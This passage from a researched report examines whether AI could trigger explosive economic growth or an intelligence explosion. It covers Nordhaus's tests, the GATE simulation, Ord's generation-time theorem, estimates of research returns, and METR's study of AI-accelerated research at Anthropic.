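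The last test addresses the argument by Google's chief economist, Hal Varian, that statistics miss the benefits of digital technology. Nordhaus agrees that the statistics understate growth in some sectors, such as mobile phones. But if computers were improving much faster than the statistics showed, productivity should have surged in the industries that use them, and he found no broad surge.

The two dates in the table come from extending recent trends until each share reaches 80%, roughly the level at which growth takes off in the simulation, so they are a poor guide if what machines can do changes suddenly. The tests also depend on Nordhaus's model. In an economy with weak links, where the elasticity is below 1 and capital's share can stay near a third, several of the tests could fail even while machines steadily took over the last human tasks. The results are evidence against a singularity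 that was already under way by about 2015, but much weaker evidence about one that starts after AI can replace most workers.

The final article, Nordhaus (2021), appeared before the recent wave of AI investment. Jones and Tonetti found that computers' share of income has fallen since 2000, which also points away from a singularity, although Nordhaus measured the value of the capital, not the income it earns.

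The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now updates Nordhaus's six indicators every month and uses fixed rules to rate the evidence for a takeoff from each one. The lab warns that positive readings would be consistent with AI-driven explosive growth but would not prove that it was coming.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab also expects interest rates to rise greatly in such a transition. This is consistent with the household equation, in which people who expect to be much richer will lend only at a high rate. With ρ at 2% and θ at 2, expected consumption growth of 2% a year implies an interest rate of 6%, while growth of 30% implies 62%. Unlike productivity, interest rates could therefore rise before the acceleration began, if lenders expected it.

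### When innovators are displaced too quickly

Even if households are willing to save, companies invest in research only if they expect to earn enough from it. Aghion and colleagues warn that AI could slow growth, or even end it, if some steps in innovation still need human researchers. A new product earns money until a better one takes its customers, and if AI shortens this period, people have less reason to do their part of the research.

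A simple formula shows how strong the effect can be. Let π be the yearly profit from an innovation, i the interest rate and μ the average number of times a year that a rival would displace it. The innovation is then worth

V = π/(i + μ)

An innovation that earns $10 million a year in profit is worth $67 million if the interest rate is 5% and rivals take ten years on average to displace it. If they take a month on average, it is worth only $830,000, and a company would not pay $5 million for the human step, however much the innovation benefited everyone else.

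Growth could continue, because displacement also depends on research. If every rival also had to pay $5 million for a human step, companies would cut back on research until each innovation lasted long enough to cover its cost. In this example, that happens at about two innovations a year. Research would stop altogether only if machines could displace an innovation without a new human step, for example by copying the product or designing a close substitute.

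Governments could strengthen patents, offer prizes, or pay researchers directly, as they already do in universities. A shortage of private profit is therefore a less rigid limit than a shortage of land. The objection also applies only while people remain essential to research, because once machines do every step, an innovation only has to earn back the cost of the machine time that produced it.

### How GATE chooses investment

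Epoch's *GATE* (2025), a simulation of AI and the world economy, replaces the constant saving rate with the choices of an imaginary planner, who divides output among consumption, computing hardware, research on hardware and software, and ordinary capital. The planner looks ahead and maximises the same kind of utility as the household above. More computing power lets AI take over more tasks, which raises output and funds further investment.

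*GATE* includes adjustment costs, which make rapid expansion expensive. To add an amount I to the capital stock K, the economy must spend

I + aI²/(2K)

where *a* is roughly the number of years over which the stock can double without serious extra cost. If *a* is 5, adding 10% to the stock costs 12.5% of its value, but doubling it within a year costs 350%. Similar costs apply to computing hardware.

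In the AK model with *a* at 5, a constant saving rate and no depreciation, raising sA from 0.3 to 1.2 raises capital growth from 20% to 52% a year. Without adjustment costs, growth would rise from 30% to 120%. Adjustment costs of this form slow the acceleration considerably but do not cap growth, which still rises with the square root of A when A is high.

The announcement of Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) reported growth during automation of 2 to 20 times the recent world average of about 3% a year. Potlogea and Ho's *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025) reports that, with GATE's default settings, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI can do 30% of tasks and passes 30% once AI can do 50–70%. The simulation reaches 23% as early as 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely.

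Growth can be this fast despite bottlenecks because automation happens so quickly. *GATE*'s default elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.6. If machines could do 30% of tasks in unlimited quantities and all the displaced workers moved to the rest, the effective supply of labour would rise 2.5-fold. With labour's share at two thirds and no extra capital, output would rise by 83%. Growth would average 22% a year if this took three years, but only 2% a year if it took 30.

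The speed of automation depends in turn on enormous investment. The planner spends $25 trillion on AI in 2025, or 24% of world output. Potlogea and Ho explain that workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, so bringing full automation forward is worth a great deal of spending. Epoch AI described spending 10% of world output on computing hardware as a 50-fold increase over the level at the time, so the planner's AI budget is roughly 100 times actual investment in hardware.

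Potlogea and Ho added three optional features to make the model more realistic. The first makes AI research look only a tenth as effective to the planner, because companies can't capture all of its benefits. The second gives the planner a 50% chance of being in a world where AI can never do more than 30% of tasks. Together, these two reduce initial investment from 24% to about 15% of output. The third prevents workers from moving to new tasks when AI takes over their old ones. With all three, growth is still 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, and it becomes explosive around full automation.

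Potlogea and Ho see the gap between simulated and actual investment as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but they acknowledge that *GATE* may be wrong in ways that investors can see. The second explanation deserves at least as much weight, because the model assumes that AI can replace people at physical tasks without robots and that the planner faces no competitors, regulators or taxes. If investors know that these omissions matter, the simulated investment and the resulting growth are both too high. In its documentation, Epoch AI describes the results as conditional forecasts and trusts the general patterns more than the numbers.

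*GATE* leaves out AI's effect on ideas in the rest of the economy, so it cannot produce a finite-time singularity. Technology outside AI stays fixed, and models of this kind usually predict that growth levels off after full automation. Epoch left this effect out partly because including it would make consumption unbounded for many parameter values, which is hard to handle when a planner has to compare entire futures. The omission makes simulated growth too slow, but *GATE* also leaves out obstacles to investment, which makes growth too fast, and nobody has measured which error is larger.

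## Delays in the feedback loop

Adjustment costs make rapid expansion expensive, but some steps take time however much a company spends. An AI system can't help to build its successor until it has been designed, trained and deployed. The one-variable loop leaves out this delay because every improvement in A raises research input instantly. Ord shows that including the delay removes the singularity unless the delay shrinks towards zero. He also shows that the usual power-law equation obscures the possibility of growth that accelerates forever without becoming infinite in finite time.

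### Between exponential growth and a singularity

Let the yearly increase in A be any positive function of A:

dA/dt = f(A)

A small gain dA then takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level A₀ to infinity gives the blow-up date:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

A singularity occurs exactly when this integral is finite. For the power law, with A starting at 1, the integral is 1/(ε g0) if ε is positive and infinite otherwise, which agrees with the earlier solution.

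Ord's main example of the hidden possibility is

dA/dt = k A log A

The growth rate is k log A, so it rises without limit as A grows. But the integral of 1/(A log A) is log(log A), which also rises without limit, though extremely slowly. A therefore takes forever to reach infinity. To find the path, write u for log A. The equation becomes du/dt = ku, so the logarithm of A grows exponentially, and

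A(t) = A₀^(e^(kt))

This is double-exponential growth. If k is 2% and growth starts at 2% a year, the growth rate doubles every 35 years and reaches 16% in year 104. That is a Type I explosion, which the power-law equation can't produce. In Tadepalli's model, which also uses power laws, self-sustaining acceleration and a finite-time singularity occur under the same conditions.

The logarithm could come from researchers who learn a little from each other. If A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution is proportional to log A, going from a thousand researchers to a million doubles the growth rate. In the power-law loop with ε = 0.39, the same increase raises the growth rate 15-fold. Kurzweil proposed this equation in 2003, partly because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

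Few functions lie in this range. Squaring the logarithm is enough to produce a singularity, which comes in year 50 with the same starting values. In the other direction, even a slight tendency for ideas to get harder to find can eventually slow growth down. Ord says he would treat the possibility as a footnote if delays didn't make it much more likely.

Whether growth counts as faster than exponential also depends on the scale used to measure it. Chess ratings are logarithms of a measure of playing strength, so when a program's rating rises steadily, its strength grows exponentially. A singularity still appears on a logarithmic scale, because if a quantity goes to infinity by some date, so does its logarithm. This is useful for AI because there is no agreed unit of ability.

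### A loop that takes a fixed time

Ord calls the time one turn of the loop takes the "generation time". If the generation time is always one year and each turn adds f(A) to A, there can be no singularity, however fast f rises. The loop completes only finitely many turns before any given date, and each turn adds a finite amount.

Suppose A starts at 1 and each one-year turn of the feedback loop adds A². A is 2 after one year, then 6, 42, 1,806 and 3.3 million in the following years, and more than 10 trillion after six. The continuous equation dA/dt = A² starts at the same rate but reaches infinity after one year, when the stepwise version has only doubled.

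Each turn of the loop roughly squares A, so growth is again double-exponential. This was a rare exception among continuous equations, but a power law with an exponent above 1 normally produces it when the generation time is fixed. Even if the generation time varies, a singularity is impossible as long as that time never falls below some positive minimum.

### The two conditions for a singularity

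If generation times can shrink without limit, a singularity becomes possible again. Let T₁, T₂ and so on be the lengths of successive turns, and let ΔA₁, ΔA₂ and so on be the improvements they bring. Ord proves that A has a singularity if and only if

T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, and

ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … is infinite.

A finite-time singularity requires both conditions. The first allows infinitely many turns of the loop before a finite date. Without it, only finitely many improvements can arrive by any date. The second rules out improvements that shrink so fast that they add up to a finite level, as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … adds up to 1.

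A finite-time singularity requires the generation times to have a finite sum, so it isn't enough for them to approach zero. If the nth turn takes 1/n years, the first thousand turns take 7.5 years, the first million take 14.4, and the total grows without limit. If the nth turn takes 1/n² years, all the turns together take 1.64 years. The improvements don't need to grow, since adding 1 to A each turn is enough, and so is adding 1/n on the nth turn.

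Ord illustrates the sharp division with two loops. In one, the nth turn takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. In the other, the nth turn takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds 1/n to A. Only the second has a singularity, which it reaches shortly after year 100. But if A starts at 1 in both, it passes 10^600 in just over two years in the first loop, while in the second it has risen by only about 69 after 50 years. The theorem is correct about which loop has a singularity, but it is a poor guide to which would change the world first.

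### Solomonoff's and Moravec's models

Solomonoff's 1985 model, as Ord describes it, is the simplest loop that meets both conditions. Computers double in speed every two years, and AI systems running on those computers do the research. After the first doubling, the researchers think twice as fast and need only one year for the next. The one after that takes half a year, and so on:

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

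Moravec later found that the total time can be finite even if the speed doesn't double with each generation. If the nth generation of machines is n² times as fast as the first, the generation times are 2/n² years and add up to 3.3 years. If it is only n times as fast, they are 2/n years and the total is infinite.

Both versions assume that every generation takes the same amount of research work, but chip progress has needed more and more researchers. If each doubling took twice as much work as the last, the generation time would never fall.

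Hardware is the more serious problem, because in Solomonoff's series the tenth doubling takes 34 hours and the twentieth takes two minutes, including the time to manufacture the new chips. The table shows the results if generation times halve as he assumed until they reach a minimum and then stay there.

| Shortest possible generation | Speed after 4 years | Speed after 6 years | Eventual growth per year |
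|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 4 times | 8 times | 1.4-fold |
| 1 year | 8 times | 32 times | 2-fold |
| 3 months | 32 times | 8,192 times | 16-fold |
| 1 week | 256 times | 10^33 times | 10^15-fold |
| No minimum | infinite | – | – |

If the feedback loop has a minimum delay of one week, the model has no singularity, but growth would still reach physical limits almost immediately. With a one-year minimum, growth only shifts from one exponential to a somewhat faster one.

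### Why doubling times can mislead

Forecasts of AI progress usually report doubling times, which mix up how long a turn takes with how much it achieves. A turn that takes one year and doubles A has the same doubling time as one that takes two years and quadruples it. Ord writes the relation as

doubling time = T / log₂(factor by which A grows in one turn)

In the example where each one-year turn adds A², the growth factors are 2, 3, 7, 43 and 1,807, so the doubling time falls from 12 months to 7.6, 4.3, 2.2 and 1.1. A stays finite because every turn still takes a full year, and the number of doublings in each year rises as fast as the doubling time falls. Someone who saw only the doubling times might add them up as a shrinking series and wrongly predict a singularity within months.

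A few observations of rising growth can't show whether a singularity will occur. Ord gives the example of an AI measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If that pattern continued, the growth rate would rise forever but stay finite at every date. Whether there is a singularity depends on how the loop behaves all the way to infinity, so data from a limited period can't confirm or rule one out without strong assumptions about the form of the equation.

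### What sets the minimum

AI research contains feedback loops of different lengths. In Ord's examples, developing a successor to the lithography machines that print today's most advanced chips takes decades, improving the training process takes months, and improving a scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and instructions, takes seconds. An AI system could rewrite its own scaffold thousands of times a day. Ord expects the gains from these rewrites to run out quickly if the model stays the same, so the fastest loops probably can't sustain an explosion without the slower ones.

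Chan and colleagues consider training the most important delay for software and report that a run can take three months or more. They say it is unclear how far companies can shorten training or avoid it by improving existing models, and that direct evidence is lacking on how much such delays would slow progress. Eth and Davidson's shrinking training runs meet Ord's first condition only if the runs can keep shrinking forever.

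Experiments set a minimum time for each cycle of the feedback loop. A company can run a thousand tests at once, but when each test's design depends on the previous result, extra researchers and chips don't help much. If the loop includes new chips, the time factories take to make them adds to the delay.

### How much a delay changes

Li and colleagues take up Ord's point by adding a delay to the continuous loop. An improvement adds to the research workforce only after a deployment time D, while ideas get harder to find immediately:

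dA/dt = c A(t)^φ A(t − D)^λ

Writing B for A^(1−φ) simplifies this to

dB/dt = C B(t − D)^r

where c and C are constants. During the next D months, the right-hand side depends only on values of B from the previous D months, which are all finite. B can therefore rise by only a finite amount in that time, and the same reasoning applies to every later period. Any fixed delay rules out a singularity, whatever the value of r.

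The returns to research still determine whether growth accelerates. At r = 1 the delayed loop grows exponentially, and below 1 growth fades. Above 1, log A is eventually multiplied by r in every period of length D, so the delay turns a Type II explosion into a Type I explosion. With a three-month delay and r = 1.39, A is eventually squared about every 6.4 months.

A delay also makes the acceleration much slower at the start. Using the loop without a delay, Chan and colleagues estimate that the pace of software progress would rise tenfold in about 17 months if r is 1.39 and the first doubling takes 4.5 months. The ninth doubling would then take only about two weeks, much less time than a training run takes today. With a three-month delay, progress is only 2.3 times as fast after 17 months if software starts at about the same pace, following a period of steady growth. Software is then about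 55 times as efficient as at the start, compared with about 500 times without the delay. This calculation applies the delay to every improvement, so it understates the acceleration if many of them take effect within days. Li and colleagues warn that their proof doesn't cover a loop with an additional, instantaneous channel.

Once the generation time stops falling, growth depends on how much each generation improves on the last. In the delayed loop with r above 1, the percentage gain per generation keeps rising, so growth keeps accelerating. Ord finds it plausible that each generation would instead bring a constant percentage gain. Growth would then be exponential, at a much faster rate than with human researchers, and would later level off as A approaches a ceiling. The main reason to favour his version is that continued acceleration would require a much larger workforce to achieve much more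 in the same few months. Chan and colleagues note that economists have tested the idea production function on growth of a few percent a year, and that it may not hold for enormous amounts of research labour, because researchers have to solve some problems in sequence.

Although A rises in steps, a continuous model can still describe an intelligence explosion well while generations are shortening in a regular way, before they reach their minimum length. Suppose the first generation takes six months, each one doubles A, and each is 10% shorter than the last. If the minimum is one week, the pattern lasts for 31 generations, in which A rises two-billion-fold. If the minimum is three months, it lasts for only seven, and A rises 128-fold. How long continuous models remain useful therefore depends on how far companies can shorten the loop.

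Ord doesn't think his argument makes AI research safe. Even a constant tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of progress every year. In an interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, recorded in July 2026, he said that AI improving itself probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, but he didn't rule it out. In his paper, he suggests requiring the leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for initial training and for the reinforcement learning that follows it.

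## Estimates of the returns to research

However long the delays are, growth can only accelerate if the returns to research, r, are high enough. On a balanced growth path, ideas grow r times as fast as research input, so r is the ratio of two growth rates:

r = g_A / g_R

The threshold for the one-variable loop is 1. Estimates for different fields run from about 0.14 for corn to about 5 for computer chips.

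### What can distort the ratio

The ratio equals r only while growth is steady. If research input jumps, as it has in AI, technology takes time to catch up, so the ratio understates r. If growth is slowing, the ratio overstates r.

Research input is also hard to measure. Economists usually divide research spending by the price of research, which for a team of people is their wage. AI companies spend on both researchers and computing power, and computing power gets cheaper every year while wages don't. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* points out that no standard price index fits this mixture, and proposes weighting the growth of each input by its share of spending. These weights are right only if an extra dollar would buy the same amount of progress whichever input it was spent on.

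The choice of price index can change the conclusion. Suppose a laboratory doubles its research budget every year. A third goes to researchers, whose wages rise by 5% a year, and two thirds to computing power, whose price falls by 30% a year. Research input then grows 2.5-fold a year, but adjusting the whole budget for wages would give only 1.9-fold. If software efficiency grows 2.2-fold a year, r is 0.86 with the first figure and 1.22 with the second.

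Leaving out an input has a similar effect. There are hardly any public estimates of what AI companies spend on data, and none of what they spend on running AI systems for research. Leaving out the cost of running AI systems may not have mattered much so far, because coding agents' share of OpenAI's research compute was almost zero before it rose 100-fold. If the agents accounted for 5% of research spending after that rise, they had added only about 5% to research input.

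Even with perfect data on steady growth, economists could estimate only the ratio r = λ/(1 − φ). For example, r is 0.32 when λ = 1 and φ = −2.1, and also when λ = 0.5 and φ = −0.55. A sudden change in research input would distinguish these cases. If research increased tenfold, ideas would at first grow ten times as fast with λ = 1, but only about three times as fast with λ = 0.5. Economists could in principle use such episodes to estimate λ and φ separately, but this is difficult because discoveries arrive after an unknown delay and money tends to flow into fields that are already about to advance.

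### The economy, chips and crops

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) measured research productivity, the growth rate of ideas divided by the amount of research. They calculated the amount of research as spending divided by the wage of highly educated workers. In the United States, the amount of research rose about 23-fold from the 1930s to the 2000s, while the economy's productivity growth fell by almost half. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of about 41, or 5.1% a year.

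With λ = 1, research productivity is proportional to A^(φ−1), so it falls 1 − φ times as fast as ideas grow. Dividing the growth rate of ideas by the rate of decline in research productivity therefore gives r, which equals 1/(1 − φ).

| | Yearly fall in research productivity | 1 − φ | r | Rise in research input per doubling of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American economy | 5.1% | 3.1 | 0.32 | 8.6-fold |
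| Chip density | 6.8% | 0.2 | 5 | 1.15-fold |
| Corn yields | 9.9% | 7.2 | 0.14 | 150-fold |
| Soybean yields | 7.3% | 6.3 | 0.16 | 80-fold |
| Wheat yields | 6.1% | 6.8 | 0.15 | 110-fold |
| Cotton yields | 3.4% | 2.5 | 0.40 | 5.7-fold |

Research productivity fell at broadly similar rates in all these fields. The values of r differ so much because the number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35% a year, while crop yields grew by only about 1%. Keeping up the pace of chip progress eventually took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, but the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times over the same period.

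The value for chips is the only one above 1, and it is probably too high, because chip makers also benefited from optics, materials and software that other industries developed. If half of the effective research had come from such sources and grown by 20% a year, r would be 2.6. The value also depends on how progress is measured. Bloom and colleagues got an r of 2.5 (1 − φ = 0.4) when they used the productivity of the semiconductor industry instead of chip density.

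The crop figures count only research that makes seeds more productive. Adding research on protecting crops from weeds and pests raises r for corn to 0.22. For cotton, it removes the decline in research productivity, so even the direction of the trend can depend on which research is counted as part of the field.

### From chess programs to language models

In their Forethought report, Eth and Davidson adjust the software estimates from *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). That paper, by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, compares ways of estimating the idea production function, from the simple ratio of growth rates to Bayesian methods. Its central values, from 0.8 for chess to 3.5 for logic problems, suggest much better returns than in the economy as a whole, but the interval for image recognition includes the threshold.

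Estimates of algorithmic progress vary even more for language models. Gundlach and colleagues put the yearly efficiency gain in initial training at 1.5-fold for small models and 2.5-fold for frontier models, while Ho and colleagues put it at threefold in 2024. For initial and later training combined, Whitfill and colleagues estimated 3.5-fold in 2025 and Ho estimated tenfold in 2026. Research inputs have grown too, with staff numbers at the leading companies rising two- to threefold a year and the stock of AI chips 3.3-fold. The table shows what these figures imply for r.

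| Yearly efficiency gain | r if research input doubles each year | r if research input triples each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| 2.5-fold | 1.3 | 0.83 |
| 3-fold | 1.6 | 1 |
| 3.5-fold | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 10-fold | 3.3 | 2.1 |

Respectable estimates of r fall both above and below 1, partly because researchers do not observe algorithmic progress directly. They measure how much capabilities have grown, subtract what extra training compute should have contributed, and attribute the rest to algorithms.

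The subtraction gives the wrong answer if better algorithms, like the Transformer, help more as compute grows. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an extreme example in which capabilities equal training compute, T, multiplied by either T or algorithmic efficiency, A, whichever is smaller. While A is below T, capabilities rise in proportion to A, as in the usual model. But if T stays at 100, capabilities can't exceed 10,000, however good the algorithms become.

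### A condition with three factors

Tom Cunningham of METR and eight other economists published *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* in September 2026. They estimate the whole loop by combining r with two other quantities. Capabilities are measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The loop accelerates by itself if

r × u × v > 1

Here u is the proportional increase in research input from one more ECI point, and v is the number of ECI points gained from a given proportional increase in algorithmic efficiency. The unit of capability doesn't matter, because a larger unit would raise u and lower v by the same factor.

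Cunningham and colleagues set r to 1 because they take efficiency to triple each year and assume that research input does too. They set v to 6.5, the slope of ECI scores against the natural logarithm of training compute. They assume that better algorithms raise capabilities exactly as much as an equivalent increase in compute would, so each doubling of efficiency adds 4.5 points to the ECI score.

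With these values, u must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. AI research productivity therefore has to rise by at least 15% for each ECI point (17% if the gains compound). Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have been at the threshold if switching to the newer model had made its research 15% more productive.

No study has measured u, so it is estimated from a survey. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. The estimate assumes that AI gave engineers no clear productivity gain in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its first coding agent, since one well-known trial even found that AI slowed experienced programmers down. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, the loop would have 56% of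 the strength it needs.

The calculation takes its productivity gain from one model and its ECI score from another, but this makes little difference. The gain per point would be 10% if the true gap was 14 points and 8% if it was 18. The survey is a much larger problem. In METR's own survey, technical workers reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. A gain in people's productivity also raises research input less than proportionally, because research needs computing power as well. The table assumes r = 1 and, in its last column, that labour accounts for a third of research input.

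| Productivity gain over 16 ECI points | Gain per point | Loop strength if all research speeds up equally | Loop strength if only labour does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 2% | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| 2-fold | 4% | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 4-fold | 9% | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| 12-fold | 17% | 1.01 | 0.34 |

The result is just as sensitive to r. If software efficiency improves tenfold a year, r is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 8% per point. The 9% estimate would then exceed the threshold, provided the fourfold gain applied to all research.

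Cunningham and colleagues suggest a second way to estimate u. An older study of how training compute trades off against the compute used to run a model implies that one ECI point is equivalent to having 15–30% more AI researchers. Multiplying this percentage by the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers gives u. For u to reach 0.15, that share would have to be at least half, and at the lower end of the 15–30% range even 100% wouldn't quite be enough. This is weak evidence because the trade-off figures come from two separate studies of older models, but it leads to the same conclusion as the survey without relying on anyone's opinion of their own productivity.

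### Why the loop may be getting stronger

The 9% is an average over more than a year of progress, but the condition depends on the gain from the next point. If the first ten of the 16 points had contributed nothing and the last six had produced the whole fourfold gain, each of those six would have added 26%, well above the threshold.

There are good reasons to think the gain per point has risen. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 did far more for research than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Anthropic compared its models' choices about what to do next in AI research with those of its human researchers. Claude models from 2025 made the better choice half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, although more code doesn't mean proportionally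 more progress.

The three factors also omit the feedback loops through cheaper copies and chip purchases, which could add to the total. But a shortage of experimental compute would lower u, and Whitfill and Wu's two estimates differ on how much that matters. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop was not self-sustaining but might become so in the near future.

### Two more sceptical estimates

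In a September 2026 guest post on the blog Noahpinion, the futurist Ramez Naam estimates that the loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times as strong as it is now to sustain itself. This implies a present strength of 0.1 to 0.2, compared with 0.56 in the calculation that uses the fourfold survey gain. The labour adjustment accounts for most of this gap, since it lowers 0.56 to 0.19.

Naam draws on data that OpenAI published about its own research. Without human help, OpenAI's models completed 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. They had an 80% success rate on tasks of about 15 minutes, and did no better in July 2026 than their average since January. On METR's benchmark, Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% success rate on three-hour tasks. In Anthropic's data, AI collaborates on or leads more than 90% of research tasks but completes none of them autonomously.

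These figures are strong evidence that benchmarks exaggerate how well AI works alone, although the tasks aren't directly comparable, as Naam acknowledges. They are less informative about the strength of the loop, because an assistant that needs help every 15 minutes can still make a researcher several times as productive, and u includes that gain whether or not the assistant is autonomous.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas base their scepticism on costs. According to Noahpinion, they find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of progress requires more research spending than the last. They also estimate a model of the feedback loop and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

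Neither finding alone shows that the loop is below the threshold, since growth can explode even when φ is below 1. An r of 1 would also produce rising costs per unit on a scale like the ECI, where equal steps represent equal percentage gains. If spending triples each year and the index rises by a constant number of points, each point costs three times as much as a year earlier, even though technology keeps pace with research input. Rising costs are evidence against an explosion only if they rise faster than better AI can raise research input.

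### METR's investigation of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published a study of whether AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's staff had worked with the company's data from mid-August to late October. Anthropic supplied internal benchmark scores, records of algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, measures of training compute and about 15 interviews with key staff. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the report at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

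The main result relies on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judges overall that Anthropic improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

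METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports its guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If compute growth didn't change, algorithmic progress must have accelerated by a larger factor than overall progress. Suppose training compute grew 4.5-fold a year throughout, and algorithmic efficiency used to grow threefold a year. For AECI to rise 1.9 times as fast, efficiency would now have to grow about 30-fold a year, or 11-fold at the lower end of the confidence interval.

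A doubled pace doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself, because staff and computing power were still growing, and a single large improvement in AI assistance could temporarily produce the same acceleration. The loop can sustain itself only if each new model adds enough to research input, and the public evidence on that comes from surveys.

According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Taken literally, this doubling would put the loop above the threshold if the newer model scores less than 4.5 ECI points higher than Mythos 5, or less than 1.5 points higher if labour is only a third of research input.

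However, these answers came from informal polls on Slack, and METR considers them very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount. METR (2026) had already criticised a survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

The AECI result has weaknesses too. The index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may overstate the general improvement. Epoch AI gives the same warning about its finding that several AI measures began to rise faster around 2024, when companies released the first reasoning models. That earlier acceleration probably came from a new training method, and a similar change may have contributed to the more recent one. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025.

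Outsiders can't check most of the report's reasoning because Anthropic, which had the right to redact it, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR saw no bottleneck likely to stop further progress within 12 months, but has little confidence in this because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more data. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that METR takes no payment for its work, although AI companies give it access to their models. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee, cites critics at OpenAI and Google DeepMind who object to the missing evidence and suggest that spending on compute, which is growing even faster than capabilities, explains the progress.

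### What Anthropic has published

Anthropic's own estimates of the acceleration have risen quickly but remain below a factor of two. Mowshowitz reports that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical document released with the model in September, gave a factor of at least 1.5. The later card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. METR explains that its own figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released. The three numbers are therefore successive readings of the same company index, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

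Anthropic has been more definite that AI speeds up its research than about how much. Hyperdimensional reports that the company wrote, in a filing for its planned stock market listing, that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, responded that many of METR's conclusions match his own, but that it is hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up the company's research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints his statement, in which he promises the company's own analysis within weeks. He defends the redactions by arguing that a detailed account could help competitors speed up too.

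### Faster thinking or more copies

All estimates of r from historical data describe people. AI researchers may have a different λ, and it could be higher or lower.

Extra researchers duplicate each other's work, but one who thinks faster doesn't have this problem, since each step can build on the last. If N researchers all think s times as fast, and their experiments keep up, the idea production function becomes

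dA/dt = δ s N^λ A^φ

The rate of discovery is proportional to the speed at which researchers work, whatever the value of λ. At λ = 0.5, having 100 times as many researchers makes discovery 10 times as fast, while having the same number think 100 times as fast makes it 100 times as fast. Noahpinion quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects an automated researcher to do about 50 times as much work per week as a person, because it works faster and never stops. At λ = 0.5, this would have the same effect as having 2,500 times as many people. The advantage shrinks if the researcher has to wait for experiments.

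Extra copies of an AI model could add less to research than extra people, because copies are likely to try the same things first, whereas human teams bring together people with different training and habits. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam reviews experiments with many AI agents working in parallel. More agents solve a large number of separate problems faster, but their ability to solve harder problems improves less and less, and may stop improving. If φ were 0.5, r would be 1.5 with a λ of 0.75 for people, but 0.8 with a λ of 0.4 for copies of one model. Naam expects his conclusion to need revision as evidence accumulates, and companies could also train more varied models.

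### Why ideas get harder to find

Whether φ carries over to automated research depends on why research gets harder. One explanation, from Benjamin Jones's *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), is that as knowledge accumulates, each new researcher has to learn more before contributing anything. He finds that inventors make their first invention later in life, specialise more and work in larger teams than they used to.

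AI could avoid much of this burden. Every person has to learn a field from the beginning, but a company can train a model once and then copy it. A single model can also know several fields that no person could master together. If the burden of knowledge accounted for half of the economy-wide value of 1 − φ, removing it would lower 3.1 to 1.55 and raise r from 0.32 to 0.65. Removing the burden would raise r above 1 only if it accounted for more than two thirds of that value.

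Samuel Kortum's *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997) offers an explanation that would apply equally to research done by machines. He treats research as a random search in which a new technique is useful only if it beats the best so far. Suppose the chance that a technique is at least x times as good as some basic level is x^(−k). After n attempts, the best technique is typically about n^(1/k) times as good as that level, so doubling its quality takes 2^k times as many attempts. This gives the idea production function with λ = 1 and 1 − φ = k, and therefore r = 1/k.

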